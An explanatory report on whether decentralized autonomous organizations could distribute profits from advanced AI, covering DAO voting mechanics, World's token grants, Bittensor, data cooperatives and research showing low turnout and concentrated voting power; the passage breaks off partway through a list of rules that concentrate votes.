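# What the governance of decentralized organizations shows about sharing gains from advanced AI

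## What would it mean to share AI profits through a decentralized organization?

Advanced AI may shift a large part of the world's income from workers to owners of capital. Economists call AI "transformative" if it could do every economically valuable task better than a human. If such systems took over the economy, employers would have little reason to pay wages, and most income would go to the owners of AI models, data centers and robots. Researchers and campaigners have therefore proposed ways to share the gains, from new taxes to a fund that belongs to everyone on Earth. Some would put the money in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote on shared rules and money held in software on a blockchain.

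Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a shift of income from wages to capital could widen inequality even if nobody bought or sold a share. The ability to earn a wage is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain, while capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The paper cites US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock. As capital's share of income grows, the distribution of income comes to look like the distribution of ownership. The paper concludes that lasting reductions in inequality would most likely come from giving everyone a stake in capital, or from paying everyone a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

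Either policy needs some institution to collect the money and pay it out. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) calls for universal AI dividends, progressive taxation and decentralized governance. Earlier, *Welfare Without Taxation* (2018) proposed that open-source businesses run by AI could fund a basic income, and pointed to DAOs as a sign that the technology was arriving.

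### How a proposal becomes a payment

A blockchain is a database that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers check each new batch of entries against common rules, so no single operator can add a false payment or delete a real one. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and carries out its rules automatically. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) consists of smart contracts and the people who can vote on what those contracts do. Members vote with governance tokens, which are digital units that people can buy and sell. The money they control is called the treasury. Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote, even if a few people hold most of them.

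Suppose a team of developers wants a grant from Uniswap, the DAO behind the largest decentralized exchange on the Ethereum blockchain. The process starts when a DAO's creators decide how many tokens to issue and who gets them first. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), the usual recipients are the DAO's treasury, the project's contributors and investors, and early users, who may get some for free.

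Holders of UNI, Uniswap's token, must delegate their tokens before the tokens can be used to vote. They can delegate to their own address or to a delegate, someone who votes with other people's tokens. The tokens stay in the holder's wallet, and Uniswap's *Glossary* states that the holder can switch delegates at any time.

Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, requires the team to post its idea on a public forum for at least seven days and then run a five-day trial poll, which needs 10 million UNI in favor. Neither step moves any money. To call a binding vote, the team needs 1 million delegated UNI, or a delegate with that many who will submit the proposal on the team's behalf.

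The team submits its proposal as code. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide to a widely used set of ready-made voting contracts, works through an example of such a grant. The proposal contains a description in ordinary language and one instruction, which transfers a stated amount to the team's wallet. Only the instruction has any effect, so voters need a way to check that the description matches it. Uniswap's voting sites include a simulator that shows what the code would change.

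After a two-day wait, the software records how many votes each address has and uses that record for the whole vote. This prevents a holder from voting, sending the tokens to a second wallet and voting again. Voting then stays open for seven days.

When voting closes, the contract checks that more votes are for than against and that the proposal has met its quorum, the minimum number of votes it needs to be valid. Uniswap's quorum is 40 million UNI in favor. An older Uniswap glossary expressed the quorum as 4% of UNI, and OpenZeppelin gives 4% as the usual setting elsewhere. OpenZeppelin's standard module also counts abstentions toward the quorum, while Uniswap counts only votes in favor. In an imaginary DAO with 100 million tokens and a 4% quorum, 3 million tokens vote for a grant, 1 million vote against and 1.5 million abstain. Under Uniswap's rule the grant fails, because only 3 million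 tokens count toward the quorum of 4 million. Under OpenZeppelin's rule it passes, because the abstentions raise the count to 4.5 million, so the support of 3% of the tokens can be enough to spend the DAO's shared money.

An approved proposal goes into a timelock, a mandatory delay before execution, which lasts two days at Uniswap. The delay gives people who dislike a decision time to leave before it takes effect. OpenZeppelin recommends that the timelock contract hold the funds. After the delay, anyone can trigger the payment. The program then sends the tokens to the team's wallet, and no treasurer or bank has to sign. At Uniswap, the process takes at least 23 days from first forum post to payment.

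Voters pay fees to vote on a blockchain, so DAOs also hold votes on ordinary websites such as Snapshot, where somebody then has to carry out the result. Balietti and colleagues warn that a DAO may not honor such a vote.

### How many DAOs there are, and how much they hold

A March 2025 draft of *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of active DAOs above 10,000, with more than 3.3 million voters. Its figures for DAO treasuries, from the tracking site DeepDAO, rise from $520.7 million in January 2021 to $22.5 billion in March 2025.

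Stricter counting considerably reduces the number of DAOs. On October 5, 2026, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, took the full list of 7,864 organizations on Tally, a website where DAO members propose and vote. Only 3,234 had ever recorded a proposal, and 2,295 were left once the researchers removed test versions and discontinued ones. They found 636 with a distinct, interchangeable token on a live blockchain. They could reliably match 54 of those to a token in a market database, and 25 of the 54 had completed a proposal in the previous year. The 25 are not a count of all active DAOs, because the need for market data removed most candidates. But the 54 are among the better-documented DAOs, and more than half of them had gone a year without completing a proposal. DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025* reported that proposals had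 already fallen by between 60% and 90% that year at six large DAOs, including Uniswap.

Proposals for sharing an AI windfall often start from profits of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. One percent is more than $1 trillion, over forty times what all DAO treasuries together held in March 2025.

### What supporters hope for

Part of a DAO's appeal is that anyone with an internet connection can use a blockchain, whereas no national tax office or welfare agency serves the whole world. The favorite example is ConstitutionDAO, which Balietti and colleagues describe as raising over $40 million within days, from thousands of people in many countries, to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution. It lost the auction, and its smart contract refunded the contributors. This is good evidence that a DAO can quickly gather money from people who already own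 cryptocurrency, but not that it can distribute money to the billions who don't.

Supporters also want accounts that anyone can inspect. A DAO's payments and on-chain votes all appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can audit its treasury without permission. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, add that a DAO's votes are binding. They contrast this with Google in 2018, when about 4,000 employees petitioned against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare and management gave up a military contract. The employees had no formal vote, so management could later reverse the decision. In this view, members of a DAO could have voted to make the policy binding.

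Running an AI fund through a DAO would protect members against rule changes made in secret or outside the procedure, including by a firm or a government, but it would not make the rules permanent. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes rules on a blockchain as ones that "cannot be stopped or altered", which is roughly right for a single, finished smart contract. But members of a DAO can vote to change its rules. In Uniswap, for example, a successful proposal can rewrite the voting contracts themselves.

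How much control voters have depends on how the DAO is set up. OpenZeppelin's timelock has an administrator role that decides who may queue and execute transactions. The people who launch a DAO can assign that role to a second account during setup, and OpenZeppelin's guide urges them to give it up promptly. If they don't, they can bypass the voters. Some DAOs let a guardian or a small security council pause the system or override a decision in an emergency, which Madhwal and colleagues treat as a separate layer of authority alongside voting. Voters also rely on ordinary companies to run the websites they vote through. One of these companies, Tally, wound down in April 2026, and Uniswap told its members that another firm, Scopelift, would keep the voting app running.

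The last hope is a political one, that a DAO could let the people who receive AI profits decide how to split them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, a critique of plans to share AI profits after the fact, describes a scenario in which a few people decide how to split less than 2% of a company's profits among billions, many of whom may have lost their jobs to AI. Cong and colleagues accept that DAOs have real advantages over companies, including open records and a say for users, but only where control is widely spread. Clifton and colleagues also worry about concentrated control, because one person can pose as many by running multiple wallets, and a coordinated group can acquire enough tokens to take over a treasury.

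### Four decisions behind any sharing scheme

Any plan to share AI profits has to settle who pays in, who is entitled to a share, who can change the rules, and who holds the money. A DAO offers a serious answer to the last two questions but much less of an answer to the first two.

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) cannot make a company pay into it. A smart contract controls only the assets already sent to it, and an AI company's profits are held in bank accounts under ordinary company law. The obligation to pay has to come from a tax or from a contract the company signed, such as a windfall clause, which is a binding promise made in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the poor fit between decentralized governance and the centralized structure of AI companies as a barrier to adoption. *Welfare Without Taxation*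 suggests that a DAO could instead own an AI-run business from the start, with customers paying straight into its smart contracts and the software setting aside a share of every sale. But such a business would have to compete with the leading AI firms, and it would not share out those firms' profits.

Which firms pay also matters. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to become the scarce input to growth, and their share of income to rise toward 100%. If they are right, a scheme that binds only AI model developers could miss much of the money.

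People have to make the moral and political choice of who is entitled to a share of AI profits before software can apply it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has suggested a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. A blockchain records addresses rather than people, so it doesn't show whether a thousand addresses belong to a thousand people or to one. To pay each person equally, a DAO would therefore need an outside identity check.

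A DAO can help with rules and custody, though less of that help comes from voting than one might think. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that none of the voting methods popular among DAOs strictly requires a blockchain. A foundation could poll the same people in the same way. But it could not easily copy the DAO's direct connection between the vote and the money, with no board in between that might ignore the result. That connection covers only assets on the blockchain. If an AI fund owned company shares or bank deposits, some legal owner would have to hold them, and the members would have to rely on that owner to carry out their decisions.

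Windfall clause proposals start instead with the firm's promise to pay. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that published the original proposal, acknowledged significant unresolved issues about how to implement it. In principle, a firm could pay out money under a windfall clause and a DAO could manage it.

### A payment is not a vote

Sharing the profits of AI and sharing control over it are separate aims. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) shows that people often confuse them when they talk about "democratization". They are easy to confuse in a DAO, because one token can give its holder both a right to money and a right to vote.

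Most governance tokens have given their holders a vote but no share of revenue. DL News reported that the share of decentralized finance projects that pass revenue to token holders tripled in 2025, to only 15%. A system that pays people without giving them a vote is also simple to build. A smart contract could divide whatever it receives equally among registered addresses every month, with no proposals, delegates or quorum. World, a project that scans people's irises to confirm that each is a distinct human, already gives tokens to the people it verifies.

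If the same tradable token carries the dividend and the vote, a recipient who sells it because they need cash gives up both, and the buyer gains a say over everyone else's payments. A personal entitlement that nobody can sell avoids this, but whoever controls the treasury by vote can usually still redirect it. The designers of a fund could prevent that by writing the payment into a contract that voters cannot change. They would then have to get it right the first time because, as Balietti and colleagues point out, a flaw in unchangeable code cannot be fixed.

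## Which projects already try to share AI gains through tokens and votes?

A few projects have built parts of a system for sharing AI gains, but no DAO has yet distributed an AI windfall, and no AI company has yet earned profits of 1% of gross world product to distribute. The closest attempt is World, formerly Worldcoin, which has given tokens to millions of people after scanning their eyes. Other projects pay people in tokens for contributing to AI systems, or aim to pay them for the data that AI companies train on.

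### World's plan for a basic income

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded World with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. Blania runs Tools for Humanity, the company that builds the Orb, the project's scanner. The Orb photographs a person's irises and checks that the same person has not signed up before. People who pass get a World ID, a digital credential stored on their phone. In many countries, they have also been able to claim WLD, the project's token.

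At an event OpenAI hosted in late 2023, Blania said the founders had assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive and wanted a way to spread the resulting wealth across all of humanity. World would supply a list of real people and a payment network, so that a basic income could reach them "independent of governments". Blania expected online services to use World IDs first, to keep out bots. Global governance of AI systems would come next, then experiments with basic income, and eventually payments to the whole world. Blania called the project a moonshot that might fail for many reasons.

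The tokens also had a commercial purpose. Blania said PayPal had spent $70 million building its first network of users, and that a new currency might provide billions of dollars' worth of incentives for the same purpose. A grant of WLD was therefore both a small trial of basic income and a sign-up bonus. Blockworks' *Empire Newsletter* called World "a universal basic income scheme". The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* treated the tokens as a sign-up bonus, reporting that World was winding down "token-incentivized growth" to concentrate on paid identity checks. That change fits better with a sign-up bonus than with a basic income, because a company has a reason to cut a bonus once it wants paying customers, whereas people who depend on a basic income need it to continue.

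### Who gets the tokens

World's creators capped the supply of WLD at 10 billion tokens for the first 15 years. According to Fortune (2023), they set aside 75% for the project's community, 13.5% for investors, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% as a reserve. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) noted that they had raised the share not going to the community from 20% to 25% before the launch.

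The community's 75% share is 7.5 billion tokens, less than one for each person on Earth. World therefore cannot give everyone as much as early users received. Blockworks counted 163 million WLD in grants to 3.93 million digital wallets by about May 2024, or roughly 41 tokens each. After 15 years, those who govern the network may create up to 1.5% more tokens a year and decide who gets them. But 1.5% of 10 billion is 150 million, or about a fiftieth of a token per person.

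Users have also had to share the supply with others. On launch day, up to 143 million tokens could circulate, including 100 million lent for three months to trading firms outside the United States to make WLD easy to buy and sell. World Foundation, the nonprofit that manages the token treasury, also pays many of its costs in WLD, including fees to Orb operators. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* describes a single transfer of 93.7 million WLD to Tools for Humanity for completing several project milestones. That is more than half of what all users had received by May 2024.

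In May 2024, grants to users made up about three quarters of the tokens in circulation. Tools for Humanity's website now lists about 932 million tokens distributed and 18 million people verified. Judging by market figures, about 3.5 billion tokens were in circulation by July 2026. If the 932 million includes every grant, users have received only about a quarter of the circulating supply.

### Where the money comes from

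World can create tokens at almost no cost, but recipients who need to pay rent have to sell them, so the money in this basic income has come from the buyers of WLD. This is how World could give out so much. Blockworks estimates that the grants up to May 2024 were worth $752 million on the days people received them, while the whole project had raised $492.5 million by July 2026.

No AI company appears to have paid a share of its profits into World. The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026) breaks down the $492.5 million raised for World. Venture investors put about $240 million into Tools for Humanity, earlier token sales by the foundation and its related entities raised $200 million, and the July 2026 sale raised the remaining $52.5 million. The investment firm Pantera Capital led the July sale, joined by Bain Capital Crypto, Susquehanna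 Crypto and Eightco, a listed company that holds WLD as a treasury asset. The buyers agreed not to sell their tokens for a year.

The foundation stated that these tokens "do not represent investment interest or rights to profits or returns". A spokesperson said that WLD gives investors no equity in Tools for Humanity. Altman has a role in both World and OpenAI, but this gives token holders no claim on OpenAI's profits. The foundation hopes that fees from apps that use World ID will eventually cover the network's costs. Those fees would come from checking identities, so the basic income would still not be funded by AI profits.

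An AI company could share its profits through World by buying WLD or by paying verified people directly. If it spent $1 billion buying WLD on the open market, the cash would go to whoever sold, including traders and early investors, and any rise in the price would benefit holders in proportion to their tokens. If it instead split $1 billion equally among the 18 million verified people, each would get about $55. Direct payments would require World's list of people and a way to pay them, but not WLD. A payment network for this partly exists. The Block's *World launches 'World Money' super app* (2026) describes an app, released in September 2026 in more than 150 countries, that can hold and send digital versions of ordinary currencies. For now, the app gives verified users higher rewards on some savings products, which mainly helps people who already have savings.

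### What people have received

In the spring of 2024, a verified World user could claim a grant about every two weeks. The average grant was 5 WLD, then worth $24.20. Blockworks counted 35 million grants, or about nine per wallet, and put the average lifetime payment at roughly $200. The money reached millions of people without passing through a welfare agency, which is the best evidence in World's favor.

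How much a person gained depended heavily on when they sold. WLD traded at around $2.76 on its first day in July 2023. Coinlive gives a peak of $11.82 in March 2024 and a price of about $0.25 around the end of April 2026. By the July 2026 token sale, the price had risen to $0.37. A grant of 5 tokens would have been worth $59 at the peak and $1.25 two years later. If someone kept the average 41 tokens from the first year of grants, their holding fell from about $200 in May 2024 to about $15 in July 2026. Recipients of a basic income need to know roughly what next month's payment will buy, and WLD's price varied too much for them to predict that.

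The sums are also small compared with the problem World set out to solve. At the July 2026 price, the entire community allocation of 7.5 billion tokens would be worth about $2.8 billion, or 35 cents for each person alive. An AI windfall of 1% of gross world product would be more than 350 times that total.

World has reached far fewer people than its founders hoped. In late 2023 Blania reported 2.3 million verified users and 300 Orbs in use, and hoped that a couple of million people a week would be joining a year later. An average of just over 100,000 a week have joined since then. *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (Gil, 2026) reported job cuts at Tools for Humanity and noted that World had missed its goal of scanning a billion people. The 18 million verified so far are less than 2% of that goal.

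Governments account for some of the gaps. World did not offer its token in the United States at launch because it feared the securities regulator. The Block lists seven places, including Spain, Kenya and South Korea, where authorities have opened investigations into World's collection of biometric data or imposed limits, suspensions or fines. Whether a person could join and claim tokens has therefore depended on where they live, although Blania wanted a basic income that did not depend on governments. Any global fund that needs to confirm who its members are will probably face the same difficulty, because each check takes place in some country and under its privacy law.

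### Who controls World

The leaders of World have promised that a DAO will run the project. Schwartz (2023) interviewed Blania and Remco Bloemen, the foundation's head of protocol, in December 2023 for *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization*. They described a future in which a DAO would take over decisions from Tools for Humanity and the foundation, other manufacturers would build Orbs, and developers could offer ways to prove personhood without an iris scan. Blania gave no timeline because, he said, different groups meant different things by decentralization. At the time, two of the foundation's three directors had been early employees of Tools for Humanity, which was the only maker of Orbs.

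Almost three years later, the promise is still only a plan. The Block reported in July 2026 that World Foundation oversees the protocol's governance, grants and network operations. The foundation is a Cayman Islands company with no members, owners or shareholders. It says it has a board of four directors, as Biometric Update also reported in October 2024. The board also controls World Assets, a British Virgin Islands subsidiary that distributes the community's 75% of the tokens. The people who receive those tokens therefore have no formal power to replace the directors who decide how to distribute them.

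The foundation's founding documents set out a process by which a DAO could send recommendations to the board. The directors would have to make their "best efforts" to carry them out, subject to the law and their legal duties as directors. This is weaker control than Uniswap's, where an approved proposal executes without further consent. At World, a vote to make a payment would take effect only after four directors had considered it. Members who wanted to challenge a refusal would have to go to court in the Cayman Islands, where the smart contract's guarantee would be of little use to them.

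Even a DAO that controlled the foundation would not control the whole project. Tools for Humanity, a separate, for-profit company, develops the hardware and software, and The Block still described World in September 2026 as a project under that company. A DAO also might not put ordinary users in charge. Eightco holds more than 283 million WLD, about 8% of the circulating supply, according to a company statement that AAP carried in July 2026. Under token-weighted voting, Eightco would have as many votes as about 5 million average users, though World IDs could also support one vote per person.

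World therefore makes the four decisions behind any sharing scheme in a mostly conventional way. Buyers of WLD supply the money. Verified people in permitted countries are entitled to a share, alongside the investors and staff who received tokens from the start. A board can change the rules and also holds the undistributed tokens. The unusual part is the register of 18 million people who have each shown that they are a distinct human being.

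### Altman's turn to collective ownership

Altman has since lost some confidence in universal basic income, the idea that World was meant to serve. He told The Atlantic, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did," as quoted in JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the interview to April 30, 2026. Altman, who had earlier helped fund a $14 million study of cash payments, still thought that a fixed payment could be useful, but that it would not be enough once AI upset the balance between labor and capital.

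The newsletter writer Weeks quotes Altman as now preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". If AI makes some companies extremely rich, a share in those companies, or in the computers they depend on, would grow in value along with their profits, while a fixed payment would stay the same until somebody raised it. Growiec and colleagues make a similar case for giving everyone a stake in capital.

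WLD does not meet this new standard because it is not a stake in computers or companies. A token could in principle represent such a stake, but someone would first have to hand over the shares or hardware, or the money to buy them. Altman's remarks leave most of the design open, including who would give up ownership and whether the new owners would have a vote. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper suggests a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth.

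### Networks that pay for AI work

Unlike World, Bittensor pays people for what they contribute. It is a blockchain network whose contributors earn tokens for supplying computing power or models. The network is made up of "subnets", each of which organizes a particular kind of AI work, such as training or running models. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Bittensor uses token-weighted voting to govern its subnets and decide how to distribute rewards across the network.

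These votes affect money more directly than World's planned recommendations would, because changing the reward rules changes what contributors earn. But the rewards do not come from the profits of leading AI companies. They are tokens, and as with WLD, contributors can live on them only if other people want to buy them. An AI company could become a customer of such a network, but it would then be paying for a service, as it does for electricity, rather than sharing its profits.

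Bittensor also gives a share to a much narrower group. It rewards people who own suitable hardware or have the skill to build models, and a person who has lost a job to AI may have neither. If computing hardware comes to earn a growing share of the world's income, a network that pays hardware owners will spread that income among more owners than a single company would, but the income will not reach people who own no hardware. Contributors keep the tokens they earn, so there is no common fund to divide among everyone else, which makes Bittensor more like a market with votes over its rules than a dividend.

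### Cooperatives that sell training data

Nearly everyone produces data, so a data cooperative could include people who own no data center. It would pool its members' messages, health records or other material, license the collection to AI developers and divide the fee. Members could vote on which buyers to accept, what to charge and how to split the proceeds, and a smart contract could hold the fee and pay it out. Vana is a blockchain network designed for such pools.

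Unlike World's design, this one gives AI companies a reason to pay. They would be buying something they need, so nobody would have to tax them or persuade them to be generous. But the price would depend on what the data is worth to a buyer on the day of the sale. If a cooperative of 1 million people licensed its data for $10 million, each member would get $10. If the model trained on that data later earned $10 billion, the members would get nothing more unless their contract gave them a share of the revenue. The developer could refuse such a term and buy from someone else.

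Members might also struggle to enforce a contract after the sale. Data is easy to copy, and a smart contract can release a payment but can't track what a buyer does with the files. To charge for each use, a cooperative would need proof of which data went into which model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes research on proving how a developer trained a model, but finds that existing methods fall far short of what the most advanced models would require. For now, a data cooperative would have to rely on audits and courts, like any other licensor.

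The entitlement would also be uneven. Buyers will pay more for rare medical records than for ordinary chat messages, and a data cooperative has no obligation to people outside it. Members could vote to divide the money more fairly among themselves, but their votes could not provide a share to people whose data nobody wants to buy.

### What the votes control

In all these projects, voters have no control over the AI models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey first released in June 2026 by researchers from universities and blockchain companies, finds that decentralized governance has "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community". Some blockchain projects, including Modulus Labs and Giza, are exploring DAOs to manage networks that run AI models and prove that the results are genuine. Even in these projects, governance covers the network's technical settings, not the models.

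AI companies have tried asking the public about their models without handing over control. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model to follow. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. OpenAI funded similar experiments. One of them, Inclusive.AI, borrowed voting methods from DAOs to involve underserved groups, and tested how token distribution and the voting rule affected the outcome and how fair people thought it was. The survey concludes that such efforts have not been meaningfully adopted and that companies have little commercial incentive to give up control.

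Token votes also face a technical obstacle. Unlike a DAO's treasury, a model sits on a company's own servers, so a vote recorded on a blockchain changes nothing unless the company acts on it. The survey suggests requiring developers to deposit money in advance, which they would lose if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as the voters decided. This again depends on methods of proof that do not yet work for the most advanced models. The developer would also have to agree to make the deposit, and a company that doesn't want to share control has little reason to agree.

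## Who takes part in DAO votes, and who decides them?

In a typical DAO vote, more than 90% of tokens go unused, and a few large voters cast most of the rest. Researchers have found this with different samples and methods, but they disagree about how much damage it does. Most of them judge damage by a DAO's assets or token price, which are poor measures of whether ordinary members are treated fairly.

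### Counting tokens, accounts and delegates

Turnout, the share of eligible votes that are cast, varies greatly depending on what one counts. In a hypothetical DAO with 100 million tokens and 10,000 members, some members have delegated a total of 20 million tokens to five delegates. Delegate A has 8 million votes, B has 5 million, C has 3 million, and D and E have 2 million each. Nobody can vote with the other 80 million tokens because they haven't been delegated.

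If A, C and E vote on a grant, they cast 13 million votes. Turnout is then 13% of all tokens but 65% of delegated tokens. Three of the five delegates (60%) have voted, but that is only three people in a DAO with 10,000 members.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half the votes, so a higher number means power is more widely spread. Here it is 2, because A and B hold 13 million of the 20 million delegated votes. But B did not vote on the grant. A's 8 million votes were more than half of the 13 million cast, so the coefficient among votes cast was 1.

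Economists also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all voters' shares. It approaches 0 when many voters have tiny shares and equals 1 when one voter has everything. In this example it is 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10², or about 0.27.

### How many vote

Cong and colleagues found an average turnout of 6.3% across 2,988 proposals at 216 DAOs between 2020 and 2024, a figure Balietti and colleagues repeat in their review. Turnout here means the votes cast on a proposal divided by the number of tokens in circulation when it appeared, so the figure is not the share of members who voted. The average proposal attracted 2,369 voters, some of whom had far more tokens than others.

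Turnout on routine proposals is probably even lower, because the researchers studied only the quarter of each DAO's proposals that drew the most votes. They contrast the turnout they measured with that at US public companies, where investors vote 70% to 80% of shares.

Madhwal and colleagues looked at on-chain votes on up to 20 recent proposals per DAO. In the median DAO, voters used 4.3% of the token supply. A few DAOs had much higher turnout, which raised the mean to 9.4%. These figures slightly understate participation because the total supply includes treasury tokens that nobody should be voting with. Turnout was also low among delegates, even though they had been set up to vote. At the median, the number of voters on a typical proposal equaled only 3.2% of the number of registered delegates.

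Counting accounts gives a higher turnout. Laturnus (2023), in *The Economics of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 2,377 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain from 2017 to 2022 and divided the number of voters by the number of members. On average, 23.9% of members took part in votes held on ordinary websites and 10.9% in votes on the blockchain. Many of these DAOs were small, with a median treasury of about $310,000. An account with one token counted as much as an account with a million, and one person can own several accounts. Balietti and colleagues cite another study in which turnout among eligible voters fell to between 1% and 2% in the latest votes.

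### Why a small holder stays away

Not voting can be sensible. Suppose a good result would save a DAO's treasury $10 million. Someone with a millionth of the tokens would gain $10. If that person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, the vote would be worth one cent to them, but reading the proposal might take an hour. A holder with 10% of the tokens would gain $1 million and have a much better chance of changing the result, so they could afford to pay someone to read every proposal.

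More generally, a holder who cares only about money will vote if

p × s × V > c

where p is the chance that their vote changes the result, s is their share of the tokens, V is the total gain to all holders, and c is the cost of voting. A small holder has both a smaller s and a smaller p. Abstention therefore does more than shrink the electorate, because it removes small holders first.

DAO voting has what economists call a free-rider problem, because everyone benefits when a member votes carefully, but only that member does the work. Laturnus compares DAOs to business partnerships, where the temptation to leave the work to others grows with the number of partners. A DAO has some advantages over a partnership because its public records make it easy to see who contributes. But members who dislike how others run the DAO can quickly sell their tokens, which is often easier than trying to win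 a vote.

Transaction fees explain only part of the low participation. Participation in Laturnus's sample was more than twice as high where voting was free, but the free votes and the votes with fees took place in different DAOs, so fees may not account for the whole gap. The 6.3% average that Cong and colleagues report comes from Snapshot, where voters pay no fee. Cong and colleagues put more weight on the time and technical knowledge that voting requires, and note that voters are rarely paid for it.

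### Who casts the votes

Cong and colleagues found that, on the average proposal, the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the votes cast and the largest voter alone held 37.5%. The summary at the start of their paper attributes the 76.2% to a different group, "blockvoters", whom they define as voters with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal. The body of the paper gives that group's share as 75.7%.

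On a proposal with average turnout and average concentration, the top tenth of voters would decide the outcome with about 4.8% of the tokens in circulation. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a paper in the business journal *Management Science*, reports similar results for a larger sample. Across 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024, the three largest voters cast 68% of the votes on average, and the median number of voters was 28.

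Cong and colleagues conclude that power is more concentrated in DAOs than in companies, where shareholders with at least 5% of the stock together own 39% on average and the largest owns 26%. But this compares shares of votes cast in DAOs with shares of all stock in companies. If three quarters of a company's shares vote and all its large shareholders take part, their 39% of the stock becomes 52% of the votes, and the largest shareholder's 26% becomes 35%, close to the 37.5% for the largest voter in a DAO. On this basis, the main difference is that a DAO's largest voter may need only 2% or 3% of the tokens to have this much influence, while a company's largest shareholder needs about a quarter of the stock.

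Powerful people in companies also face legal limits on what they can do to everyone else. By contrast, Appel and Grennan point out in *Decentralized Governance and Digital Asset Prices* that DAO token holders owe one another no fiduciary duty, meaning they have no legal obligation to act in one another's interests.

The biggest voters are often insiders or professionals. At Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, Cong and colleagues found that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had more than twice as many votes as anyone else. Compound's chief technology officer was second, and a community member known as TennisBowling was third. Gauntlet, a firm that Compound paid to manage its risks, was also a leading voter. Such a contractor can vote on the budget that pays for its work, which would be a serious conflict of interest in a fund that employs outside managers.

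The concentration starts with the initial distribution of tokens. Cong and colleagues cite estimates that early investors receive about 29% of the tokens that go to eligible voters, and core teams about 21%. Their share of votes cast is even higher because they are more likely to vote. Concentration also tended to rise over a DAO's first 30 proposals.

Balietti and colleagues describe a study of 872 DAOs. In 7.5% of them, project owners, developers and other contributors had enough votes on average to decide the result alone. In the rest, they needed other voters to support them or not vote.

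### What one delegate could do

The number of votes cast depends on turnout. Madhwal and colleagues instead measured how many votes each delegate could have cast on October 5, 2026, with usable data for 52 of their 54 DAOs. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 41.6% of the delegated votes, the five largest held 88.7%, and the ten largest held 97.8%. The median Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together hold a majority, was 2. In the DAO with the most evenly spread votes, it was 15.

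These percentages are shares of delegated votes. A delegate with 42% may therefore control a much smaller share of all tokens, but only delegated tokens count in a vote.

A quorum is supposed to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone. Madhwal and colleagues could calculate how many delegates were needed to reach the quorum in 38 DAOs, and in 24 of them one delegate was enough. The same was true of 14 of the 23 DAOs that had completed a proposal in the past year, so inactive DAOs do not account for the result.

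In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until holders delegated more tokens. That left only 14 of the 49 DAOs with usable figures where delegates could meet the quorum together but none could meet it alone. Raising the quorum to restrain large voters may therefore stop a DAO from passing any proposals.

These figures measure large delegates' capacity to decide votes, and do not show that they collude or have overruled anyone. Delegate A in the earlier example could meet a quorum of 4 million alone and would win if nobody else voted, but would lose 8 million to 10 million if B, C and D all voted against. A large delegate may also represent thousands of small holders who chose that delegate and can withdraw their votes.

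The data could also understate concentration, because Madhwal and colleagues counted addresses, and one person may control several. They recorded a single day and left out DAOs that vote only on websites such as Snapshot, so their data can't show how often large delegates use their power or how concentrated voting power is in those DAOs.

### How registration, staking and delegation concentrate votes

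Rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons have made the problem worse. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the contracts of 48 large, active DAOs on Ethereum. They selected the DAOs in May 2024 and measured token holdings on September 1, 2025.

**Registration.** In 36 of the 48 DAOs, including Uniswap, holders must register their tokens before they can vote, often by delegating them. This helps a DAO exclude tokens that should not count, such as those in its treasury or those that staff have yet to earn. But on average, only 21% of the tokens that outsiders held were registered. If outsiders hold 100 million tokens and register 21 million, a holder who registered 10 million of those has 10% of the outsiders' tokens but 48% of the votes.

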